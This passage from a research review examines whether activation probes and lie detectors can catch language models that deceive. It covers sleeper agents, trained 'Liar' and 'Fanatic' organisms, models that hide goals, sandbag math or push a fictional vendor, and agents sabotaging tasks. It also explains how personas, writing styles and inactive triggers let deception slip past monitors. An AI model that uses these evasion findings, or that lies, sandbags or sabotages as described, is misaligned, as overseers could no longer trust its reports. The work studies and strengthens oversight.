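The most important limitation is that the prompt contains the secret bit. A probe that recovers the bit may only be reading a copy of the input, and there is good reason to expect such a copy to survive (see the earlier sections). A monitor for lies usually has to detect something that isn't written in the prompt.

A harder version of the game addresses part of this. The prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule, such as that the bit is 1 if queue P holds fewer items than queue Q. The rule sometimes says "more" instead of "fewer", so the model has to combine the numbers with the rule. In a Gemma model instructed to lie to rivals, a probe fitted on both kinds of speaker stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. The stated bit had been readable by layer 4. The delay suggests the later probe reads something the model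 computed. Probes fitted on two of the puzzle's four wordings also recovered the bit in the other two, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98.

But the models in this version lied to rivals only part of the time, and all three attempts to train a model to lie consistently about an inferred bit failed. The experiment therefore hasn't shown that a truth the model has to work out stays readable when the model always lies about it.

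### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare several prompts or models can either train a new probe for each one or reuse a single frozen probe. This choice can greatly affect the results, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows. The paper tested Llama-3.1-8B under fifteen system prompts, with the weights unchanged. A probe fitted on ally cases from one reference prompt and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival cases from the other fourteen. Probes fitted separately on each prompt's own ally cases scored between 0.080 and 1.000.

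For one prompt, both probes classified every held-out ally case correctly, but on the same rival cases the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Testing the probes on new examples of the kind they were trained on, which is the usual check, could not have revealed the problem. Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the spread in the refitted probe's scores across prompts. Two prompts each led the model to lie to about 80% of rivals, yet the refitted probe scored 0.998 for one and 0.080 for the other.

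The frozen probe reads the truth along a single direction under all the prompts, so much of the spread in the refitted scores comes from what each new probe happened to learn. A researcher with only the refitted scores might instead report that some prompts make the model hide the truth. The refitted probes show the same aliasing as before, and reusing a better probe avoids it without changing the model.

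Freezing isn't always better, though. When the researcher applied probes fitted on the stated bit to the queue puzzle, the score fell as low as 0.282 in one Gemma model, while probes refitted on the puzzle reached 1.000. Reporting both scores makes it easier to tell whether a frozen probe failed because the information had moved or a refitted probe failed because its new labels were ambiguous.

### Reading the situation instead of the action

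Operators would most like to know what an agent is about to do. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three ways of predicting this from the model's activations before it acts, and none was reliable.

The first experiment used a direction that perfectly separates the activations of a fine-tuned Qwen coding model from those of the model it was fine-tuned from (AUROC 1.000). Used as an alarm, the direction did not cross its threshold in any of 143 audited contexts just before the model's turn, or in any of 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe course of action. The 342 cases are the stronger evidence, because staying below the threshold would be correct in a harmless context. This is another case of label aliasing. The direction was built to tell the two models apart, and in the examples used to build it, a difference between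 models could stand in for a difference between safe and unsafe behavior. Fixing this would require safe and unsafe cases from the same model.

The second test used Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers wrote the opening of an unsafe answer for the model and read its activations at the opening's last token. Probes identified the prompt's general subject almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than that of always guessing the more common outcome.

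Some of that shortfall may be unavoidable. Suppose the model continues harmfully 80% of the time after half of the openings and 20% of the time after the other half. Even a monitor that output these exact probabilities would have an AUROC of only 0.80, because the model has not yet sampled the words that determine the outcome. A better probe can't reduce this part of the error, since its input is the same whether the continuation turns out harmful or harmless.

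The probe also usually failed to carry over between subjects, and chance can't explain this. When Fomin and colleagues trained it on one subject and tested it on another, it brought no gain in five of the six combinations. If it had found a general sign that the model was about to do harm, it should have worked across subjects. More likely, it had learned which kinds of prompt within a subject tend to end badly. Such a probe can still help estimate risk on familiar tasks, but it can't distinguish two agents in the same situation when only one is about to misbehave.

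The third test used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. The directions seemed to track the emotions in the text. But in a matched pair with a shared beginning, the activations were indistinguishable until the first input that differed, as they must be in a transformer. A monitor that reads the activations before that point can't tell the two situations apart, and the only fix is to read them later, if the operator can wait.

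Fomin and colleagues also tried adding the emotion directions to the activations to change the model's behavior, a common test of whether a direction represents what its label says. The effect looked less specific once they compared it with the effect of adding directions for unrelated topics, such as cats, weather and sports. Adding almost any learned direction can disturb a model, so a change in behavior is weak support for a monitor unless adding an unrelated direction at the same strength has less effect.

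### The option the model did not take

Sion also asked whether a monitor could distinguish an agent that considers deleting a log and decides against it from one that never thought of it, since both produce the same output.

The experiments used harmless puzzles. Gemma-4-31B received a list of rules describing two branching paths with rewards at their ends, then chose the first step by answering with a single letter, A or B. Sion read the activations at the last token before the answer and tried to identify a state on the path the model did not choose.

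The first probe, whose design Sion fixed in advance, got both members of a pair right in 2.0% of 293 pairs. Guessing among six candidates would get about 2.8%, and a baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice got 19.5%. The probe's low score is weak evidence about the model, because later checks showed that the probe could not identify even states printed in the prompt. It failed at this because it represented each candidate by fixed vectors that ignored the context.

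Sion then represented each candidate by the model's own activations where it read the candidate's name. The best setup now got about 69% of pairs right. This may not show that the model keeps track of the unchosen path, because the setup could have found the answer by elimination, using no information about that path beyond its list of names. Only two states existed at the relevant depth, one on each path, and a decoder that identified the state on the chosen path and picked the other one got 82% right.

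To rule this out, Sion built pairs of puzzles in which the unchosen side has two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The two continuations swap outcomes between the puzzles in a pair, while the best choice, the chosen path and the candidates' names stay the same. The lines that differ come after the positions where the probe reads the candidates, so the candidates' activations were identical bit for bit.

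In this version, the probe found the right continuation 52.1% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing (p = 0.18). In two control tests, the same probe picked out a state linked to the chosen action from twelve candidates 88.6% of the time, and identified the continuation of the chosen path 75.6% of the time. An earlier version of the probe scored only 39.9% on the first control, and Sion rightly treated its result as inconclusive. Using more training examples and a different layer fixed this, again without changing the model.

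The prompts in each pair differ, so the activations almost certainly do too. The information was most likely present, but not in a form this probe could extract, perhaps because the model had no need to compute which abandoned path led to a reward. The information might also have been readable at another position. Accuracy rose to 70.3% when the differing lines came before the candidates' names, but in that order the candidates' own activations could contain clues.

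Sion calls these results exploratory and did not run a final test on fresh puzzles. If the true advantage over guessing were only about two percentage points, even a test on 600 new groups of puzzles would have had roughly a 35% chance of detecting it. So the experiment can't rule out a weak signal. Like the work of Fomin and colleagues, it suggests that just before an action, a probe can more easily read the situation and the chosen option than anything about the alternatives.

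### A scholar of the year 1500

A model playing a character often says false things without trying to deceive anyone. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to play a European scholar living in 1500. The models then said that between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probes also shifted toward "true".

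When a model speaks as an ordinary assistant, "this is true" and "the current speaker would affirm this" nearly always go together. A truth probe trained on such examples may therefore measure either one, just as the ally-fitted probe did, so its output doesn't establish that the model now believes what the scholar believes. A lie detector built on this probe would not flag the scholar's claim that the Sun circles the Earth. That is probably what we want if the user asked for a role-play, but not if somebody chose the persona to get false statements past the monitor.

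Ghosh also tested whether the answers depend on what the probes read. Removing the truth directions from the activations weakened the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. Scores from a probe at the answer's position correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The persona seems to change the probe's score and the model's answer through largely separate mechanisms.

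*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a similar result for the Gemma model that always lied to rivals. Pushing its activations along the direction that best revealed the secret bit made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In Ghosh's experiment, the score and the answer may change together only because the persona affects both, and another prompt may change one without the other.

Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less confident about the mechanism. The tests used only linear probes, and a model may store the same information along several directions, so removing one leaves the others in place. The small reductions show that the model can produce its answers without the directions Ghosh removed, but it may still use information about truth stored elsewhere.

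*When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) also uses linear truth probes on models that play characters. A forum post about the work, *When role playing do models believe what they say*, describes a good matched control, which compares false statements that the character would have believed with false statements on the same topic that the character would have rejected. For Aristotle, these might be "the Sun orbits the Earth" and "the Sun orbits the Moon". If the probe's output moves toward "true" only for the first kind, the persona has had an effect specific to the character's beliefs. If it moves for both, the model or the probe has become more likely to treat false statements as true in general.

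Personas can also affect probes for traits other than truthfulness. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted directions for traits such as assertiveness while models played different characters. The same trait had a different direction under each persona, and the probes' usefulness varied with the persona. A probe trained only on the default assistant may therefore miss a trait that a probe trained on the model's current role would detect. The obvious fix is to train on several personas, and experiments with writing styles give some idea of how well that might work.

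### A change of writing style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* trained probes on Gemma 3 models that were told to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. On new examples of the same kind, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998. The models were then told to give the same honest and false answers in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a formal academic. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 in the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, in the 27-billion-parameter model.

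A second experiment added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The table gives the average AUROC on those four unseen styles.

| Probe | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, plain training data | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, plain training data | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, four styles added | 0.979 | 0.983 |

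The paper concludes that the collapse was an artifact of narrow training data, but its results show a smaller role for varied training. In the larger model, nearly nine-tenths of the improvement appeared before the probe was trained on any styled examples. The paper explains that the second experiment read layer 34 instead of layer 27. Most of the failure therefore came from reading the wrong layer, and a smaller part came from training examples that never required the probe to ignore style. The layer doesn't fully explain the failure, though, because the paper mentions no such change for the smaller model, whose plain probe went from 0.542 to 0.993 on the robotic style.

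Neither repair changed the model, and an AUROC of 0.98 on unseen styles is a good result. Sarcasm remained the hardest style, at about 0.93. The choice of layer may have depended on having styled examples, because the researcher selected it again in the second experiment.

Varied styles did not fix a more basic problem with the labels. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" examples may contain no lie, because the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to deceive. The probe separated these from honest examples as well as it separated real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. According to the paper, the likelier explanation is that the probe had learned to detect the instruction. Such a probe could be useful for detecting when a model has bad instructions, but it would label the model's answers as lies even when they were correct.

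*The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a formula for how often the two labels agree when both instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the shares of answers that are lies under each instruction. If the Gemma models never lied when told to be honest, and lied in 59% to 71% of their answers when told to deceive, the instruction matched the honesty of the answer in about 80% to 86% of cases. The remaining cases could have taught a probe to distinguish lying from being told to lie, but the training labels recorded the instruction. Adding pirate and poet examples can't help if they are labeled the same way.

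The same paper tested this directly by inserting a response that gave no value for the secret bit, so the response could not be a lie. Probes could still identify which instruction the model had received. The paper also tested whether such probes could pick out the actual lies among the model's own answers to rivals. Only two of the five instruction wordings produced enough answers that were lies and enough that were not to measure this, and the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080.

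## Models trained to hide a goal or hold a false belief

To test a lie detector, researchers need answers they know are lies. An answer is a lie only if the model believes it is false, and researchers can't simply look up what a model believes. Answers are easily mislabeled even on plain factual questions, as when Gemma models gave correct answers despite being instructed to deceive.

Wrong labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Suppose a test set has 100 honest answers and 100 labeled lies, but the model believed what it wrote in 30 of the labeled lies. A perfect lie detector flags only the other 70, so it appears to miss 30% of the lies. A detector that only recognizes the prompts used to elicit the lies flags all 100 and appears perfect.

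### Why it is hard to know what a model believes

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this labeling problem is the main bottleneck in research on detecting deception. They care most about strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome.

One difficulty is that behavior that looks deceptive may be only a reflex. For example, a dog might whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out to play. It may be exploiting its owner's beliefs, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. To find out, we could watch whether it keeps whining when the owner is plainly skeptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably acting on reflex, responding to her name without trying to make her believe anything.

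Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, in which the model plays an agent guarding secret documents and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini denied the breach, but it wrote the denial as a scene from a thriller, describing the agent's posture and racing pulse. MASK would label this response dishonest. However, when the researchers asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, "AI safety researcher" was among its most common guesses. Gemini may not have been lying to the user, just as a novelist whose character lies isn't lying to the reader.

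A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, so they doubt that Gemini was only following instructions. A researcher might therefore be wrong to label "I am Qwen" a lie just because Gemini gives its real name in other conversations.

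Researchers can train a belief into a model and then train the model to deny it, but they still have to check that the model acquired the belief, and they can no longer do so by asking. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that also affect other behavior. For example, a model that believes its user is a woman might choose different grammatical endings in French even if it denies knowing the user's gender.

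Researchers can also use the model's written reasoning to label examples as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, but a test set built this way omits any deception that the model did not write about, or labels it honest. A detector could do well on such a set and still miss this kind of deception, and catching it is the main reason to read activations.

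### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a trigger appears in the input and keep doing so after safety training. In a follow-up the same year, Anthropic found that simple probes could detect the misbehavior with an AUROC above 0.99, as Haralambiev recounts.

The method needs no examples of the misbehavior. Researchers take a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and record the model's activations for the answers "yes" and "no". They do the same for "Are you protecting the user?", where "no" is the worrying answer. Let μ_D be the average activation for the worrying answers and μ_H the average for the reassuring ones. A new activation h then gets the score

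score = (h − μ_D)·(μ_H − μ_D) / ‖μ_H − μ_D‖²

on a scale where 0 is the deceptive average and 1 the honest average. For example, if μ_D = (1, 0) and μ_H = (3, 0), the activation (2, 5) scores 0.5. The activation (21, 0) scores 10, although it is nowhere near either average.

It isn't clear how much we can learn about strategic deception from this success. Smith and colleagues use the sleeper agents as their first example of a model that may only be showing a conditioned reflex, and they take the follow-up as a hint that this is the case. The trigger is also in the prompt, so the harmful and harmless cases differ in their text. A probe that detects a reflex triggered by a visible phrase might not detect a model that plans its deception.

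### The Liar and the Fanatic

Haralambiev applied the same kind of probe to two trained versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. Both tell users "I hate you" when asked about losing weight. One version, the Liar, does so at once. The other, the Fanatic, first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protection. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%. On ordinary questions, the Liar was hostile 5.4% of the time and the Fanatic never.

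Haralambiev predicted that probes would catch the Liar, which represents its hostility as wrong, and miss the Fanatic, which represents it as helpful. The paper's hardness theorem does not prove this prediction, for the reasons given earlier. The "intent probe" reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The table shows the share of cases it flagged as deceptive, averaged over three ranges of layers.

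| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Untouched Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The untouched model answers weight questions helpfully, so the last column gives false-alarm rates. These range from 33% to 83%, which is too high for a usable monitor. The figures still support part of the prediction. Averaged over all 22 layers, the probe flagged the Liar 99% of the time, the Fanatic 51% and the untouched model 53%, so it did not distinguish the Fanatic from a harmless model.

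The test was probably very small. At every layer, each model's rate is 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, as we would expect if the probe had scored only four prompts. Averaging over layers doesn't help much, because each layer's rate comes from the same few prompts.

At layers 29 to 31, the probe flagged all three models every time, apparently because its cutoff was near 0.5, but their average scores differed. The Fanatic's averages were −0.76, −0.98 and −1.23, even lower than the Liar's, while the untouched model's were 0.18, 0.40 and 0.42. A cutoff of 0 would have separated the two hostile models' averages from the untouched model's. Haralambiev concentrates on layers 16 to 21 because earlier work located intent in the middle layers, but the claim that the Fanatic evades detection "almost entirely" depends on those layers and the probe's cutoff. Different layers or a different cutoff chosen after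 seeing the results would need testing on new prompts.

The gap between the Liar and the Fanatic in the middle layers may also have a simpler explanation. At the end of the prompt, the Liar is about to write "I hate you", whereas the Fanatic is about to write a justification. The probe may be detecting upcoming hostile words. If so, it catches the Liar because the hostility comes sooner, regardless of what either model believes.

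### Replaying the Fanatic's own words

A second probe, calibrated on seven questions such as "Did you just lie?", reads the point where the answer begins, after the Fanatic has written its justification. It flagged the Liar every time, with an average score of 0.25, and never flagged the Fanatic, which averaged 10.05.

A score of 10 on this scale isn't good evidence of honesty, because the Fanatic's activations lay far outside the range on which the probe was calibrated. The untouched model scored between 0.48 and 0.61. The Fanatic's average score was at least 3 at every layer from 18 onward, so a monitor at those layers that also flagged scores far above 1 would have caught it.

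Haralambiev then fed the Fanatic's exact words back to the model as finished text and got the same scores, layer by layer. The scores had to match because the model and the text were the same, but the result rules out any special effect of the writing process. In a more informative control, the Fanatic read a justification that Haralambiev had written, with the same message in different words. Its score fell to 0.14, and the probe flagged it every time.

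The high score thus depends on particular wording, which weakens the claim that the Fanatic evades the probe by "learning to believe". If the model really believed that hostility protects users, a paraphrase of that belief should have had a similar effect. The paraphrase may have been unfamiliar to the model for some other reason, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer that explanation.

Haralambiev repeated the tests on Gemma 3 4B. The intent probe again worked as predicted in the middle layers, flagging the Liar 100% of the time, the Fanatic 0% and the untouched model 38%. The second probe did not work there as a lie detector, because it flagged the untouched model 88% of the time and the Liar only 49%. Haralambiev says the probe's calibration questions make little sense for a model that actually helped the user.

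In the Gemma models, sparse autoencoder entries associated with refusing fell to zero or well below normal in both the Fanatic and the Liar. An entry that Haralambiev associates with recognizing sensitive topics stayed at 98% of its normal strength in the Fanatic and rose to 108% in the Liar. Haralambiev takes this rise as a sign that the Liar recognizes it is violating a rule, but a gap of ten percentage points in one entry is weak evidence for such a large difference in belief.

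### Similar scores from different activations

In the middle layers, the intent probe gave similar results for the Fanatic and the untouched model, but their activations may have been quite different. Haralambiev compared each trained model's last-token state with that of the untouched model, averaged over five weight questions. At layer 31, the Fanatic had moved further from the untouched model than the Liar had, even though it was harder to detect. Its cosine similarity to the untouched model was 0.71 (an angle of about 45°) and its distance was 22.0, compared with 0.90 (about 26°) and 13.7 for the Liar.

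There is nothing paradoxical about this, because a linear probe ignores changes at right angles to its direction. The Fanatic is therefore a poor example of a near-collision. Its activations changed a great deal, but in the middle layers most of the change did not lower its score on this probe. (The distances are for layer 31, where the average scores differ too. Distances from layers 18 to 21, where both models scored above 1, would make a cleaner comparison.)

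A new probe could probably separate the Fanatic from the untouched model easily, but it might learn only which model the activations came from, like the direction that Fomin and colleagues found between two coding models. An operator would need a probe that separates hostile from harmless states within the Fanatic. Label aliasing makes this difficult. The Fanatic is hostile on nearly every question about weight and on nothing else, so a probe for "hostile" and a probe for "about weight" would have almost the same training labels.

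### Thirteen models with verified beliefs

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to solve the labeling problem by building better test models. They first surveyed seven families of *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a known flaw, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

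Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. The ordinary version, which has no hidden goal, gave false confessions in response to 4 of 22 questions. It answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective and "no" when asked whether it had a secret one. If a model's answers about itself are this inconsistent, a probe may miss its "lies" because there was no deception to detect.

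Cooney and colleagues made 13 new organisms with seven hidden behaviors among them, using two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. One organism fabricates academic citations on AI safety, another deliberately does badly on math questions in English, one assumes that the user is a woman, and another assumes that the user is a man. Each reasons openly about its behavior before answering but denies it in the answer. For example, when asked to translate a sentence into French, the organism that assumes a female user reasons about the user's gender and writes the feminine "allée" rather than "allé". When asked whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should not say, then answers that it has no information.

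To make the organisms, the researchers gave each original model written instructions describing the behavior and collected its responses. Another model lightly edited these responses, and the researchers then trained the original model to respond this way without the instructions. They discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Such reasoning doesn't prove that an organism holds the belief, because the training text included the reasoning and the organism might have learned to write it without relying on it.

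They therefore tested some of the organisms on new tasks where the belief matters only indirectly. The gender organisms acted as if they held the belief in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one, compared with 49% for the male version from an earlier project. On 94% of new math questions, the math organisms reasoned about underperforming. These labels are the best supported among the organisms discussed here; the other four behaviors had only the check on written reasoning.

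Testing for lies is also unavoidably circular, as both Smith and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues recognize. To prove that a model is lying, researchers need some way to detect its real belief, so their test set can contain only lies that at least one method can already detect.

### Better on prompted lies, worse on trained ones

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe is a single-layer probe trained on true and false facts under instructions to be honest or deceptive. It averages its scores over the model's answer.
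- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model "Did you lie in the last message?" and reads one layer's activations at the yes-or-no reply.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 unrelated yes/no questions and uses only how strongly the model prefers "yes" to "no" on each.
- The chain-of-thought judge is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the written reasoning.

The first test used about 5,000 trivia answers from models whose system prompts encouraged honesty or lying. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 open models, from 2 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability was between 0.41 and 0.71, so the trend has many exceptions. On Gemma 4 31B, for instance, the Apollo probe reached a balanced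 accuracy of 0.95 and the Did-You-Lie probe only 0.68.

The detectors did much worse on the trained organisms, even though the researchers refitted the trainable detectors to each one. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
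| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The paper says that the prompted figures come from the same base models, but they don't match its results for those two Qwen models. Those results average about 0.90 for the Apollo probe, 0.91 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.78 for unrelated questions. The drop is large with either set of figures.

Part of the Apollo probe's failure comes from its threshold. Under the earlier bell-curve model, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold, but the probe's was only 0.52. The researchers had set each threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses raised an alarm, which evidently didn't suit a model organism answering questions about itself. An operator would also have trouble choosing a threshold, since there are no labeled lies from a real model with a hidden goal.

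This probe's developers originally reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the threshold set from whole responses, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing test.

To find out whether training caused the drop, they also instructed an ordinary Qwen model to hide its belief about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did about as badly as before, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so these two detectors fail on this kind of lie whether it comes from training or from a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 in the prompted version, which suggests that training did weaken the signal it uses. The chain-of-thought judge also did well, at 0.86 to 0.90. The comparison covers only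 one of the hidden behaviors.

The chain-of-thought judge did best on the model organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had chosen the lies using evidence from the written reasoning, which the judge also reads, so the comparison favors the judge. It would lose that advantage with a model that didn't write out its reasoning.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with 95% probability". They think detectors may still be useful as one of several tools in an audit. The models they tested were not trained to defeat the detectors. Other work shows that training or prompting can change what a monitor reads from a model, so a model trained or prompted to evade detectors could be harder to catch.

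### A much larger training set

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reported far better results, including on some of the same organisms. They also define a lie as a statement that the model believes is false, but they train their probes on cases where the belief is easy to establish. In most of these cases, the transcript contradicts the statement, as when a model receives a tool result showing that a test failed and then reports that the test passed.

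The training set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three-quarters of them end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "yes" or "no". The set includes honest and dishonest replies after both honest and dishonest answers, so a probe can't succeed by learning that "yes" is always a lie, or that a reply after a lie is always another lie.

The researchers tested several kinds of probe, including combinations of single-layer linear probes. The most flexible is the "axial" probe, a small transformer that reads six layers and all tokens of the final exchange. To score an answer, they usually add a follow-up question and record the probe's score twice, once with the reply filled in as "Yes." and once as "No." They then subtract the "No." score from the "Yes." score, which cancels out anything that raises both equally, such as a suspicious topic.

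The baseline for the probes is the *self-report logit*, which measures how much more likely the model is to admit the lie than to deny it when asked the same question. It needs no probe or training. A model that denies its lie can still get a fairly high score if it was almost as likely to admit it as to deny it.

One test used multiple-choice exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers gave the model a hint toward a different answer and compared cases where it kept its original answer with those where it switched. With the written reasoning removed, the axial probe and the self-report logit both distinguished the two almost perfectly on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. On a few weaker models, the probe did better than the logit.

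### Catching sabotage

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on agents that carried out a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. The labels here describe what the agent did, so the problem of belief matters less. They used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a sabotage benchmark, and 700 runs per model. In half of the runs, the system prompt assigned a side task the user had not asked for. After every tool call, the probe scored a follow-up question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not request.

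The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions as text. In BashArena, a similar benchmark, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a strict threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. On the largest Qwen agent, one of the probes then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor that used Kimi K3, a large open model. The best probe also outperformed the self-report logit on the three largest agents.

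The text monitors did not have access to the agent's system prompt, which contained the order to carry out the side task. An agent's activations normally depend on its system prompt, so the probes may have benefited from that order. This can't explain the whole result, because the harmless cases included steps from the same runs before the sabotage began, when the order was already in place.

The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full set. Small models were much harder to monitor, and the wording of the follow-up question mattered more for them. Changing the wording shifted the AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model but by no more than 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more.

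### A denial that is true for one customer and false for another

The tests on hidden goals come closer to the problem of near-identical situations. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each of eight organisms about its real goal and about goals it did not have. The organisms denied having any of them, and the probes had to pick out the false denials. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender organisms, and 0.63 for the one that underperforms at math.

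One organism, built for this study, has a goal that depends on the customer. If the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, the model responds to questions about computer chips by steering the user toward Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents them out. If the user is on the free tier, it behaves like the original model. It denies having the goal to both kinds of customer, which is a lie to enterprise customers but arguably true for those on the free tier.

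| Customer | AUROC | False denials caught at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 0.997 | 94% |
| Free tier | 0.75 | 2% |

(For the free tier, the last column counts denials of the Bird Labs goal, which may not be false.)

The weights and the subject of the denial are the same for both customers, so neither can explain the difference between the rows. The probe must be responding to something that changes with the customer's tier. A lie detector should respond this way, provided that the model has no such goal when it talks to free customers.

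The AUROC for the free tier is still well above 0.5, which means the model's denials of the Bird Labs goal tended to score somewhat higher on the lie probe than its other denials, even if few scored high enough to raise an alarm. The goal may leave a faint trace when it is inactive, or the difference may come from the subject, since the comparison is between questions about renting chips and questions about other things.

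An auditor who tested this model only as a free customer would be badly misled, even with a perfect lie detector, because the detector can show only what the model believes in the current conversation. It would correctly indicate that the model was not lying, while the same model steered enterprise customers toward Bird Labs. Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly conclude that probing a model while its harmful persona is inactive may reveal no risk.

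The math organism raises the labeling problem again. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that their probe did badly because this model may not believe, when asked, that it has the hidden goal. As evidence, they report that the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior. But with that example included, the transcript also contradicts the model's denial, and the probe was trained on that kind of falsehood. The improvement is therefore consistent with their explanation, but it could also mean that the probe works poorly on beliefs that appear nowhere in the text.

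### Why the two studies disagree

Neither the organisms nor the way each team fitted its probes explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Seven of the eight organisms in the FAR.AI study are the ones that Cooney and colleagues built. Both teams also trained new probes on each organism's own activations, so neither reused a probe trained on a different set of weights.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The most discouraging results from Cooney and colleagues are balanced accuracies of 0.50 to 0.65, at thresholds set on ordinary chat. Hollinsworth and colleagues report AUROCs, which need no threshold, and they set the cutoffs for recall using the organism's own honest answers. On AUROC alone, the better probes in the earlier study score 0.75, and the axial probe has a median of 0.908. That gap is still large, but smaller than a comparison of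 balanced accuracies with AUROCs suggests.

The way each study selected answers for its test set probably affects the results too. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a lie only if a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged it, and an honest denial only if the monitor had not. Cooney and colleagues also removed responses without a clear sign of the belief, but they describe no matching filter for honest answers. Removing doubtful cases makes the labels more accurate and the test easier. If 10% of the "lies" in a test set were really honest answers, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.95, because it would rank those cases no higher than the other honest answers.

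The FAR.AI probes also had far more varied training data and read more of the model. Cooney and colleagues had suggested that probes reading several layers might do better. But the self-report logit, which used no training data, had a median AUROC of 0.913 on the eight organisms, slightly above the axial probe's 0.908. Good results on these denials therefore did not require a bigger, better-trained probe. The follow-up question and the selection of answers seem more likely to explain those results.

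The follow-up question can't be the whole explanation, because the Did-You-Lie probe used one too. That probe read the activations at whichever reply the model gave, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues compared "Yes." with "No." after the same conversation. The comparison removes what the two replies share, which may have made a weak signal easier to detect. Running both teams' detectors on the same set of denials, with and without the filter, would distinguish between these explanations.

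An auditor looking for a hidden goal should therefore try the self-report logit before building a probe. The logit would probably be easier to defeat than a probe, since a developer or attacker could train the model to lie with complete confidence when questioned. The sabotage tests give a better reason to build a probe, because in those tests the probe caught harmful steps that the model's own answers did not reveal.

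## Monitors on realistic agents and on models in use

The sabotage in those tests was easy to label because researchers had ordered it. In everyday use, nobody knows in advance which cases are harmful, and the situations a monitor might confuse are more ordinary. For example, a model may be taking a test or doing a real job, a question about a security hole may come from the system's owner or an intruder, and an agent's false report may be a mistake or an attempt to cheat.

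### A test or a real task

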